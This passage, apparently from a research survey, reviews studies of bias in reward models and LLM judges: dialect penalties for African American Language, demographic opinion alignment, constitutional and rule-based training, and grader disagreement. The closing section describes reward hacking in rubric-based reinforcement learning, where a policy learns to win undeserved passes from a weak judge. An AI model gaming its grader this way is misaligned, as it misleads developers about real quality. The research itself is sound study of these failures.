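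Similar training may explain the overlap. Decider is a further-trained Qwen model, and its developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data. This explanation is untested, as are Rao and Callison-Burch's others. They also suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' criteria omitted, such as how good an essay must be to earn a 4. The written standard would then be partly at fault, and adding the missing conventions could correct all the judges at once. They propose rerunning the test with the raters' original instructions and sample essays for each level.

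## Dialect and demographic bias in reward models that read no rubric

A developer can add a missing convention to an LLM judge's prompt, but can't correct a scalar reward model this way because it takes no rubric as input. Any bias in the reward model's scores comes from its base model and its preference data.

### Answers in African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. For example, speakers can leave out "is" and the possessive "'s", so "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" can become "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The researchers compared it with what they call White Mainstream English, the variety that people usually treat as standard.

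The researchers built matched texts from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. They removed the programming questions, because translating a keyword can break the code, which left 1,843 items. They then used two rule-based programs to translate each prompt and both responses into African American Language. One program changes the grammar. Three speakers of the variety had checked its ten rules, and a majority accepted each rule's results at least 91.4% of the time. The other program changes spellings to reflect pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak the variety had rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

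A reward model gets an item right when it scores the better response higher. All 17 models got fewer items right in the translated version. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. The dialect must have affected how the models told good responses from bad ones, because both responses were in the same variety and a fixed penalty for dialect would have cancelled out. For the question about the partner's PIN, one model preferred a refusal when the text was in mainstream English, but preferred the response that gave the PIN away when the text was in African American Language. Another model made the opposite kind of error on a question about where to have a sick dog put down, preferring a supportive answer in mainstream English and a refusal in African American Language.

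Mire and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and compared scores for the mainstream English and African American Language versions of the same response. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.39 to 0.96 standard deviations when the prompt was in mainstream English and by 0.34 to 0.85 when it was in African American Language. A chatbot trained on these scores would receive higher rewards for replying in mainstream English, whatever variety the user wrote in. The researchers inferred this from the scores and did not train a chatbot.

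Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used standard English as more trustworthy and more appropriate to its role than one that used African American Language. The drop in accuracy is harder to defend, because no user benefits from a reward model that is worse at recognising a good answer.

The translations may explain part of both results. One translated response asks the user to "uploat" blood test results, which a reward model could reasonably treat as a typo. The researchers therefore also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets in African American Language paired with mainstream versions. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no significant difference.

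The tweets in this test were natural language but not answers to anything, so the models scored them as responses to an empty prompt, and nobody knows how that affects the scores. The machine-translated texts avoided this problem, but their language was unnatural. The study is good evidence that reward models handle rule-generated dialect badly, but it doesn't establish how they treat what speakers actually write. Mire and colleagues suggest testing this with questions and answers written by speakers in both varieties.

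### Questions in dialect with the same answer

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, changed the dialect of the question and left the answer alone. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems in mainstream English and African American Language, each with its correct answer, and ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With $x_M$ and $x_A$ as the two versions of a question and $y$ as the answer, the gap is

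$$Q = r(x_M, y) - r(x_A, y).$$

A positive gap means the answer scored higher when the question was in mainstream English. The average gap differed significantly from zero in eight of the ten models, but its direction depended on the subject. Across all ten models, the average gap was +0.43 for programming problems, −0.08 for logic, −0.14 for planning and +0.04 for mathematics, which was not significant. These effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Every model favoured mainstream English on some subjects and African American Language on others.

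The gap also varied between closely related models. It was +0.41 in a reward model that AI2, a research institute, built on the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, and −0.19 in another built on the instruction-tuned version. This suggests that instruction tuning reversed the preference instead of removing it, although the figures come from two separate reward models rather than one model tracked through training. The result also fits the earlier evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models.

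Elle then used the "greatest thing ever" question of Christian and colleagues to score single words and word fragments, some found only in the dialect texts ("wanna", "lil") and others only in the mainstream texts ("Calculate", "regardless"). The table compares the results for isolated words with those for whole questions in five of the models. Positive figures favour mainstream English. Each model has its own scale, so only the signs can be compared between rows.

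| Reward model | Whole questions | Isolated words |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on Qwen3 8B | +0.48 | −0.80 |
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | −0.22 | −1.26 |
| QRM, on Gemma 2 27B | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| AI2, on pretrained Llama 3.1 8B | +0.41 | −0.42 |
| AI2, on instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | −0.19 | −0.09 |

Nine of the ten models gave higher scores to the words found only in African American Language than to those on the mainstream list. This is weak evidence that they favor the dialect, because the two lists also differ in meaning. For example, "calculate" is on the mainstream list because the mainstream texts include mathematics problems, but it is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Still, the result counts against explaining the gaps on whole questions as the sum of small penalties for particular dialect words.

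### Why adding points for dialect does not work

A developer might try to compensate by adding a fixed number of points, $c$, whenever a question is in African American Language. The gap on subject $t$ would then be $Q_t - c$. No single value of $c$ can close every gap, because some are positive and others negative. The developer would choose $c = 0.145$ to minimize the largest remaining gap across the four subjects. That would leave a gap of about +0.29 on programming and −0.29 on planning, where the gap would be twice its original size. A correction that works for one reward model could also make another more biased. Adding 0.41 points would close the average gap in AI2's first model but widen the gap in the second from −0.19 to −0.60.

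These bonuses might also have no effect on training. The Bradley-Terry loss ignores any constant added to all the scores for one prompt, so, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, scores for different prompts need not share a scale. If $k(x)$ is the constant for prompt $x$ and $\tilde r$ is the rest of the score, then

$$Q = \big[\tilde r(x_M, y) - \tilde r(x_A, y)\big] + \big[k(x_M) - k(x_A)\big].$$

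GRPO, a widely used training method, rates each response relative to other responses to the same prompt, so $k$ cancels out. The same bonus added to every answer to a dialect question would cancel out too. *The Dialect Tax* uses only one answer per question, so it can't distinguish such a harmless constant from a change in which answers the reward model prefers. This limits what its gaps can show about harm to users.

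Adding points to *answers* in dialect would affect training, but the model being trained could then raise its score by adding dialect features to a poor answer. The bonus would also not improve the accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured, because both responses in a translated pair would receive it.

### Whose opinions reward models agree with

Reward models can also favour some groups by scoring their opinions higher. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The reward model scored each possible answer, and a softmax function turned the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Elle then compared these shares, $D_M$, with the shares of a demographic group that chose each answer, $D_G$. For questions whose $N_q$ answers form a scale, agreement is

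$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_M(q), D_G(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right),$$

where $Q$ is now the set of questions. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to make the two distributions match. Suppose that a group splits evenly between the first two points of a four-point scale and the reward model splits evenly between the last two. Every answer would have to move two steps, so agreement would be $1 - 2/3$, or about 0.33.

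The level of agreement depended mainly on the reward model. On a second dataset, of people's conversations with language models, agreement with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. The order of groups by agreement was more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models on the survey questions. Agreement was highest for people from the American South and people with less formal education, and lowest for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The order was very similar across models for income groups (0.91) but much less so for ethnic groups (0.30), so the study does not identify one ethnic group for which agreement is consistently lowest.

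The method may explain part of this ranking. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the softmax turns them into nearly equal shares. These shares match groups whose members are spread across the scale better than groups whose members cluster at one end, as people with extreme views often do. Groups clustered at one end would show low agreement even with a reward model that scored every answer the same.

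Elle also added text to the prompt to try to align the reward model with a particular group's views. The text was either a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the group's trait with its answer. None of these reliably improved agreement with the group. The effect sizes were between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models agreed with the groups better without the added text. In a separate test of stereotypes, the text made two of five reward models more likely to reward a stereotyped sentence and one less likely.

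Elle tested these older models in 2024, and the added text described a person without giving any criteria for a good answer. The result still shows why a developer can't turn a scalar reward model into an LLM judge by pasting instructions into its prompt. The model learned to score responses to a conversation, so it may treat the instructions as part of the conversation.

### Overt and covert prejudice

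The penalties for African American Language seem to conflict with the hiring experiments, in which recent language models often favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) offers a possible explanation. It distinguishes overt prejudice, which appears when a text names a group, from covert prejudice, which appears when only an indirect sign, such as dialect, points to the group. In its experiments, language models trained on human preferences could show covert prejudice against speakers of African American Language without showing overt prejudice. On this account, preference training hides racial bias learned in pretraining without removing it.

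This is also plausible for reward models because of how they are trained. Annotators usually reject hostile remarks about Black people, and each rejection trains the reward model to score such remarks lower. Mire and colleagues found that African American Language is under-represented in preference datasets, so annotators seldom make choices that could correct how the model scores the dialect. Training would then lower the model's scores for hostile remarks that name a group but leave its response to dialect much as it was after pretraining.

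However, the evidence of an advantage for names comes from language models making hiring decisions, while the evidence of a penalty for dialect comes from reward models scoring machine-translated text. None of these studies tested the same scorer on both names and dialect.

Reward models also respond to overt signs of race and gender. Demir and colleagues gave a recent Skywork reward model identical answers to prompts that differed only in a person's stated race or gender, and it scored the answers higher when the prompt said "white" or "male". Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt could produce such a gap without changing how the model compares the answers. But the gap was larger for answers that a language model had originally written for the white or male version, so the comparisons must have changed too. Demir and colleagues also cite *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based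 Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), which found that reward models change their preferences when "I am a woman." comes before otherwise identical responses.

A penalty for dialect may also reflect a model's unfamiliarity with the dialect more than prejudice against its speakers. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle measured how training on a text would change a pretrained language model's parameters, and compared these changes for pairs of texts. Their average similarity was 0.57 for two unrelated mainstream texts, but only 0.35 for the same text in mainstream English and African American Language. That is about as low as the 0.36 for a mainstream text and a copy with about 15% of its characters missing.

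Unfamiliarity explains other results less well. When language models answered the reasoning problems, rewriting the questions in African American Language lowered their accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while random character changes and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. This suggests a difficulty specific to the dialect, though it does not establish prejudice. Nobody has run these comparisons on reward models. A direct test would compare the penalty for African American Language with the penalties for an equally rare dialect that signals no racial group and for random errors that make the text equally hard to predict.

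### What a rule about group names can reach

A rule that says "do not let a person's name or stated race affect the score" has no direct effect on a scalar reward model. Annotators can follow the rule when they choose between responses. An LLM judge can read it, but the hiring experiments show that models may still respond to the name. A developer can also turn the rule into a matched-pair test by using a program to swap names and labels such as "Black" or "female".

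The same program would find nothing to replace in "What my partner iPhone PIN?" because the sentence names no group. Its missing verb and possessive ending mark it as African American Language. A rule could describe the bias by naming the dialect, but to enforce it, a developer would need a reliable way to produce equivalent texts in both varieties. The 3.01 rating for naturalness shows that existing tools are far from providing one.

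A rule about names also doesn't cover images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compared the scores that image reward models gave to pictures that answered the same prompt and differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Scores differed systematically between groups, most strongly when the prompt named an occupation. Other visual differences may explain some of this, because the images were not perfectly matched. The prompt contained no group name, so a rule excluding such names would not have applied.

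### What reward-model benchmarks leave unmeasured

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench, where Elle reports scores above 95%. RewardBench has no dialect labels, but Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over its texts and found few features of African American Language. A high score is therefore evidence about mainstream English only and does not predict how well a model handles dialect. The most accurate of their 17 models scored 89% on the mainstream items and lost 4 points when the items were translated into African American Language, while another model scored 71% and lost 1 point.

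Adding translated items to the benchmark would reveal such losses but not a uniform penalty for dialect, because both responses to each prompt would be in the same variety of English. Detecting that penalty requires items that pair a good answer in dialect with a slightly worse one in mainstream English, and items with the varieties swapped. A reward model that penalises dialect would make more mistakes on the first kind. To detect bias from stated race or gender, the benchmark would need to present the same two answers under prompts that name different groups and count how often the preferred answer changes. A constant that the reward model adds to both answers' scores for a particular prompt would not affect that count.

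## Whether training on a written specification removes bias

Developers can't instruct a scalar reward model with a rule about dialect, but they can use the rule to choose its training data. They can also train an LLM judge on examples of a specification correctly applied, instead of relying on the text in its prompt. Thousands of examples might break an association, such as the one between length and quality, that a sentence in the prompt leaves intact. But in the main methods, a language model applies the specification to those examples, and its own biases can affect the labels.

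### Constitutional AI

*AI Governance and Accountability* (2024) describes two phases in Anthropic's constitutional AI. In the first, a language model answers prompts, criticises its answers against written principles and rewrites them, and the developer trains it on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace human preferences in reinforcement learning, usually through a reward model trained on them.

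In practice, the meaning of each principle depends on how a learned scorer applies it. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model a lot of discretion.

Suppose that two answers differ by $\Delta q$ in what the principle asks for and by $\Delta f$ in an irrelevant feature, such as length. If the labelling model still favours that feature with strength $b$ after reading the principle, its choices follow

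$$\log\frac{P(\text{first chosen})}{P(\text{second chosen})} = \Delta q + b\,\Delta f.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals these log-odds, so a reward model that fits the labels well will learn the whole expression, including $b$. Suppose, with invented figures, that the labelling model picks the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time without the principle and 58% with it. The reward model will then score the longer answer about 0.62 higher without the principle and $\ln(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.32$ higher with it. The principle reduces the bias only through its effect as a prompt on the labelling model. More labels would make the estimate of $b$ more precise without making $b$ smaller. The drift that Ding and colleagues produced with edited rubrics also reached trained models through the labels.

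According to *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), both people and AI annotators favour longer answers, but AI annotators seem to focus on length at the expense of more important qualities. In that paper, a language model proposes principles that could explain an existing set of preference labels, and the researchers check how well each principle predicts the labels. A developer could use this method to find a bias, such as a preference for length, before training on the labels.

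The same procedure can also turn a bias into an official principle. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, used it to derive a ten-principle constitution from human choices. Two of the principles are to give detailed answers, and another is to elaborate. But the annotators sometimes had other reasons for their choices. When a user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!", an annotator preferred the longer of two polite requests for clarification because the shorter one seemed a little snarky. A model given only this choice could easily infer a preference for detail.

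Choosing principles by how well they match human preferences may also work against fairness. In *C3AI* (2025), principles about neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity were the weakest predictors of which response people preferred.

### Rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to leave less to the labeller's discretion. Loose instructions had caused problems with human annotators too. When ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere.

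Their method, rule-based rewards, starts by breaking a policy into propositions that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. A formula then adds these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i.$$

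Here $\phi_i$ is the probability of either a single proposition or a combination of propositions, such as the one that defines an ideal refusal. To fit the weights $w_i$, Mu and colleagues had a model write responses with specified strengths and faults, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. The total score then guides the chatbot's training directly. They argue that this preserves detail that a developer may lose by first training a reward model on labels.

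For a matched pair that differs only in dialect, the gap is

$$\Delta R_{\text{total}} = \Delta R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\Delta\phi_i.$$

Even if the grader judges every proposition the same way in both versions, so that each $\Delta\phi_i$ is zero, the ordinary reward model's full penalty for dialect remains. The rules can outweigh this penalty when responses differ on a proposition, but they can't remove it. If the grader also misreads dialect, the rules add to the gap.

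On 518 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand, average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. The researchers had tuned the grader's prompts on these responses, so accuracy on new ones may be lower. The training results concern refusals, not bias. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, training with rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and training on human feedback scored 91.7.

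A grader can also score a response on a rule that doesn't apply to it. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), Llama-3-70B rated each response against each rule, and its ratings were unreliable when the rule was irrelevant to the conversation, such as a rule about animal protection in a conversation about cybercrime. The researchers reduced the problem by using the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" as the score, which stays near zero when the model gives little probability to either.

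Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, uses the specification to shape a model's reasoning. A model receives a request and the relevant part of the specification, then writes reasoning that cites the text, followed by an answer. A judge model that also has the specification grades the results, and the developers keep the best. They then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the specification in the prompt. Afterward, during reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the specification.

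The judge therefore decides what complies at both stages. Reasoning that cites a rule is also weak evidence that the rule determined the answer, because the hiring models gave plausible reasons for decisions that depended on race.

### Graders that disagree about the same specification

If a specification settled which responses comply, it would hardly matter which model applied it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three graders, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The graders checked responses by OpenAI's models to deliberately difficult requests that each forced a choice between two values. One request asked for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson.

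Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, Claude and Gemini on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. To allow for agreement by chance, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement between pairs of graders and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The average observed agreement was about 0.72. Because the graders flagged 40% of responses on average, chance alone would give $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$. The result is 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance.

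Differences in overall strictness explain part of the disagreement. The published rates imply that Claude was stricter than o3 on about 22% of responses and that o3 was stricter on about 10%. But o3 and Gemini flagged almost the same share overall and still disagreed on 23% of responses, so strictness can't be the main reason they disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements they examined to different readings of the text rather than to oversights. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the response, which listed other topics, because it contained nothing false, while Claude failed it because leaving out established theories made it less factual. In another case, a response gave a simplified example of how a bank assesses loans. Claude accepted this as educational, but o3 treated it as financial advice that lacked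 a disclaimer.

Some conflicts were between parts of the specification itself, such as assuming that a user has good intentions and withholding risky information. Sometimes the specification wasn't detailed enough to distinguish good answers from adequate ones. For example, when a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, the graders passed bare refusals as readily as refusals that offered safer alternatives.

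If a developer had labeled these responses with Claude instead of o3, almost a third of the labels would have been different. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests, and newer graders may do better. A difference in interpretation is a systematic bias only if it correlates with an irrelevant feature, which the study did not test. Even so, a scorer trained on such labels learns one grader's interpretation of the specification, and the developer cannot tell from the specification which interpretation that will be.

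### Training a judge to ignore cues

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a judge to disregard specific cues. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and used about 16,000 training examples in three stages:

1. The judge learned from records that contained a question, answers, a rubric, reasoning and a verdict, so that it would apply the criteria it was shown.
2. It learned to prefer one verdict over another on the same answers, with changes to their order, length, format and other features that should not affect the result.
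3. Reinforcement learning encouraged it to reach compatible verdicts when scoring answers singly and when comparing them. DeepSeek-V3 shows why this is needed: it gave two rewritten sentences scores of 6 and 8, then called the same pair a tie.

The middle stage uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. For an input $x$, a preferred verdict $v^+$ and a rejected verdict $v^-$, it maximises

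$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(v^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(v^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(v^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(v^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the judge in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed earlier version and $\beta$ controls how strongly the comparison counts. The judge learns to make the preferred verdict more likely, whatever the reason for the preference.

The next table shows how often versions of the judge agreed with the reference verdicts. People had labelled only the PandaLM set.

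| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.6% | 73.8% | 66.4% |
| All three stages | 76.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |
| Without training on criteria | 74.1% | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Without training on cues | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| Without training on consistency | 74.5% | 76.8% | 68.9% |

Leaving out the training on cues lowered agreement by 1.1 points on PandaLM and by 3.4 points on FairJudge's own benchmark, which came from the same process as the training data. These figures don't measure bias. Yang and colleagues say that FairJudge reduces selected biases, but they give no before-and-after figures for order, length or any other single cue, and they did not test dialect, names or any other group-linked feature. They report that the trained judge's single scores and comparisons were consistent with each other in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% for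 the base model.

A stronger judge, the teacher, supplied the preferred verdicts. If the teacher ignores a cue that sways the student, training should weaken the student's bias. But if both favour long answers, their verdicts will seldom differ because of length, and the training pairs will contain little to correct the bias. The final stage has a similar limit. It rewards comparisons that match the scores recorded in the data, so a judge could become more consistent by applying a bias in those scores in both formats.

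A developer doesn't need a neutral teacher when the edit itself determines the right verdict. For example, if two answers swap places, the preferred position must change too. Labels built this way make $b$ zero for position, even if the teacher has a position bias. The same approach would work for dialect if translation programs were good enough. Suitable labels seem worth having, because in Barzdukas and colleagues' study of self-preference, training on them corrected more of a judge's unjustified verdicts than a written reminder did.

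### Reward models that take a principle as input

Some developers train a reward model to apply whatever principle its prompt contains at scoring time. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles and used 150 for training. Each training example contained a principle, a prompt, several responses and a ranking. To produce the ranking, four language models judged the responses, and an algorithm looked for an order that most of the models supported. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to reproduce these rankings, with the model reasoning in writing before it scored.

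One of their tests, RM-Bench, bears directly on style bias because it pairs correct answers with incorrect ones that differ in style. On its "easy" setting, the correct answer is more detailed and elaborately formatted, and on its "hard" setting, the incorrect answer is. The principle put accuracy ahead of length and presentation, and Yu and colleagues say they gave the other models the same principle in the system prompt. The last column shows easy accuracy minus hard accuracy, which would be zero if style had no net effect.

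| Model | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 89.3% | 52.6% | 36.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 69.5% | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 76.4% | 74.4% | 2.0 |
| RewardAnything | 89.4% | 84.4% | 5.0 |

Training made Qwen3-8B a more accurate scorer but did not reduce the effect of style on its scores. Accuracy rose by 13 points on the easy setting and 10 on the hard one, so the difference between them grew slightly. Yu and colleagues treat the high score on the hard setting as evidence that explicit principles mitigate bias, but the model showed almost no style effect before they trained it. The principle in the prompt may explain why the untrained model did so well, but the comparison includes no run without it.

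The training method also mattered. On a benchmark of 50 new principles, the untrained Qwen3-8B model ranked 71.3% of pairs correctly. Training it with reinforcement learning to produce RewardAnything raised accuracy to 81.9%, while training it to imitate the same data lowered accuracy to 62.3%. People checked the benchmark's rankings but not those used for training, so a preference shared by most of the four judges could have been recorded in the training data as a correct application of the principle.

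The quality of the principles also affects the result. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), principles that a model wrote for itself barely improved its scoring, but a filtered set of principles did improve it. Another system, *AdaPRA* (2026), lets the scorer revise the rubric it receives, which gives the scorer's own preferences another way to affect the result.

Principles also seem to leave more to the scorer's judgement than hard rules do. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks responses by hard rules first and breaks ties with a judge's scores on broader principles. Among the 41 to 42% of pairs that tied on the rules, these scores favoured the better response only 58 to 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These pairs may be the hardest, but they are also the ones where a small bias could most easily change the outcome.

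Tests of how well reward models follow principles rarely address social groups. PrincipleBench, from *RLBFF* (2025), has 487 samples with human labels for faults such as repetition, missing information and awkward phrasing. A grader might wrongly mark a dialect or a non-native writer's English as awkward. But the benchmark keeps only labels on which all three annotators agreed, so it probably omits many of the doubtful cases where such a bias would appear.

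### Social bias in models trained on constitutions

There seems to be no published test that measures a reward model's or judge's bias linked to social groups before and after training on a specification. The nearest evidence comes from models that answer questions. The usual test is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Its ambiguous questions don't give enough information to choose a person, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

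*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports the best-controlled comparison. Researchers trained one model on Anthropic's constitution and another on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. Everything else was the same, including the data, settings and random seeds. The model trained on the public's constitution had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions, and the two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality. It also included a principle about people with disabilities, and the difference in bias scores was comparatively large for disability.

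This suggests that the wording of a constitution can affect social bias through training. However, each constitution had only one training run, so chance differences between runs may explain some of the gap.

Bell and colleagues found that training on a written instruction to be impartial did not lower bias scores on ambiguous questions. They compared a model trained on a constitution that included an instruction to act "impartially and without bias" with one trained on a constitution derived from preferences alone, which was mostly about clarity and detail. The models' bias scores were 0.063 and 0.061, and both chose the correct answer less than 8% of the time. The method drew one of ten principles at random for each of 2,000 prompts, so the impartiality principle would have shaped only about 200 examples, and the prompts were meant to elicit unsafe behaviour, not stereotyped guesses. In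 another comparison, 6% of responses from the model trained without the impartiality principle contained discriminatory content, compared with none from the model trained with it.

A prompt had a much larger effect in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022). After seeing examples with stereotyped answers, GPT-3 answered 2.6% of ambiguous questions correctly and had a bias score of 24.7. Adding an instruction raised accuracy to 96.6% and cut the bias score to 1.9. But it also made GPT-3 much less likely to choose anybody, so accuracy on questions that did contain the answer fell from 97.3% to 51.5%.

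BBQ's standard score for ambiguous questions rewards this reluctance. It is

$$s_{\text{amb}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\,s,$$

where $s$ measures how far the answers that do name a person lean towards the stereotype. If the GPT-3 study used this formula, $s$ rose from about 25% to 56%, although it was based on far fewer answers after the instruction. The same issue complicates the result for the public's constitution, because that model also declined to answer political questions more often. Its lower bias scores may reflect weaker stereotypes or a greater tendency to say that it can't tell.

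These studies used different models, so they don't show whether prompts or training work better in general. *Reflect* (2026) reports that a model can follow principles significantly better, without further training, by reasoning about them when it answers. It recommends using the resulting answers as training data mainly to save computation. A developer may therefore be able to choose between prompting and training for an LLM judge.

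## What happens to bias when a model is trained against a rubric

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge scores a model's responses against a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. An error too small to matter in grading can matter a great deal in training, because the model learns to write the kinds of responses that the judge overrates.

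### How training enlarges a small error

Let $m_j$ be 1 if a response really meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and let $c_j$ be the judge's verdict. The weighted rubric score then splits into two parts:

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\sum_j w_j (c_j - m_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A judge's score is the sum of the score the response deserves and the judge's error. Training raises that sum, whether the increase comes from the deserved score or from the error.

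Suppose a criterion worth 10 marks out of 100 requires an explanation of a drug's side effects, and the judge wrongly passes any answer containing the phrase "side effects may occur". If 2% of the model's answers contain the phrase at first, the error adds an average of 0.2 marks. Training makes the phrase more common, because an answer with it scores 10 marks more than the same answer without it. Once every answer contains the phrase, the error adds an average of 10 marks, though the judge hasn't changed.

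GRPO, the training method in most of these studies, also rescales the scores. It turns each score $R_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the model's responses to the same prompt. If half the responses score 71 and half score 70, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 90 and 50. So when the responses are otherwise equally good, a one-point bias towards standard English, for example, would determine the whole update for that prompt.

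### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two reasons a rubric score can rise without a matching rise in quality. The first is verifier failure, where the training judge marks criteria as met when the response doesn't meet them. The second is a gap in the rubric, where the judge applies the criteria correctly but the rubric omits something important.

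The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked their verdicts but was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

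Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to pass. With $N_j = 1$ for a newly passed criterion and $J_j = 1$ if all three panel members rejected it, the weighted share of wrong passes is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j N_j J_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}.$$

With the weak judge, the share of wrong passes rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Training a larger model against the weak judge didn't prevent the rise. For models with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share in medicine again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

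The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the model was receiving more undeserved marks. The rising share of errors among the new passes doesn't show this by itself, because that share could rise just from genuine improvements running out.

Training against the weak judge improved the model at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38, then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

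Some of the errors attributed to GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, may be the panel's own. On a separate set of responses labelled by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, while GPT-4o-mini did worse.

A developer with only a weak judge can't tell from its scores when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no other judge. They show the model the rubric $C$ and have it write responses $o$ to each prompt $x$, then measure how much less probable those responses are when the same model can't see the rubric:

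$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big].$$

The logs are averages per token. $\Delta$ moves towards zero as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. $\Delta$ would not reveal a fault in the rubric, because its target is the responses written with the rubric.

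### Three kinds of judging error

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong passes, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Judging error | Share | Example of a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a reason, but the response gives only the dose |
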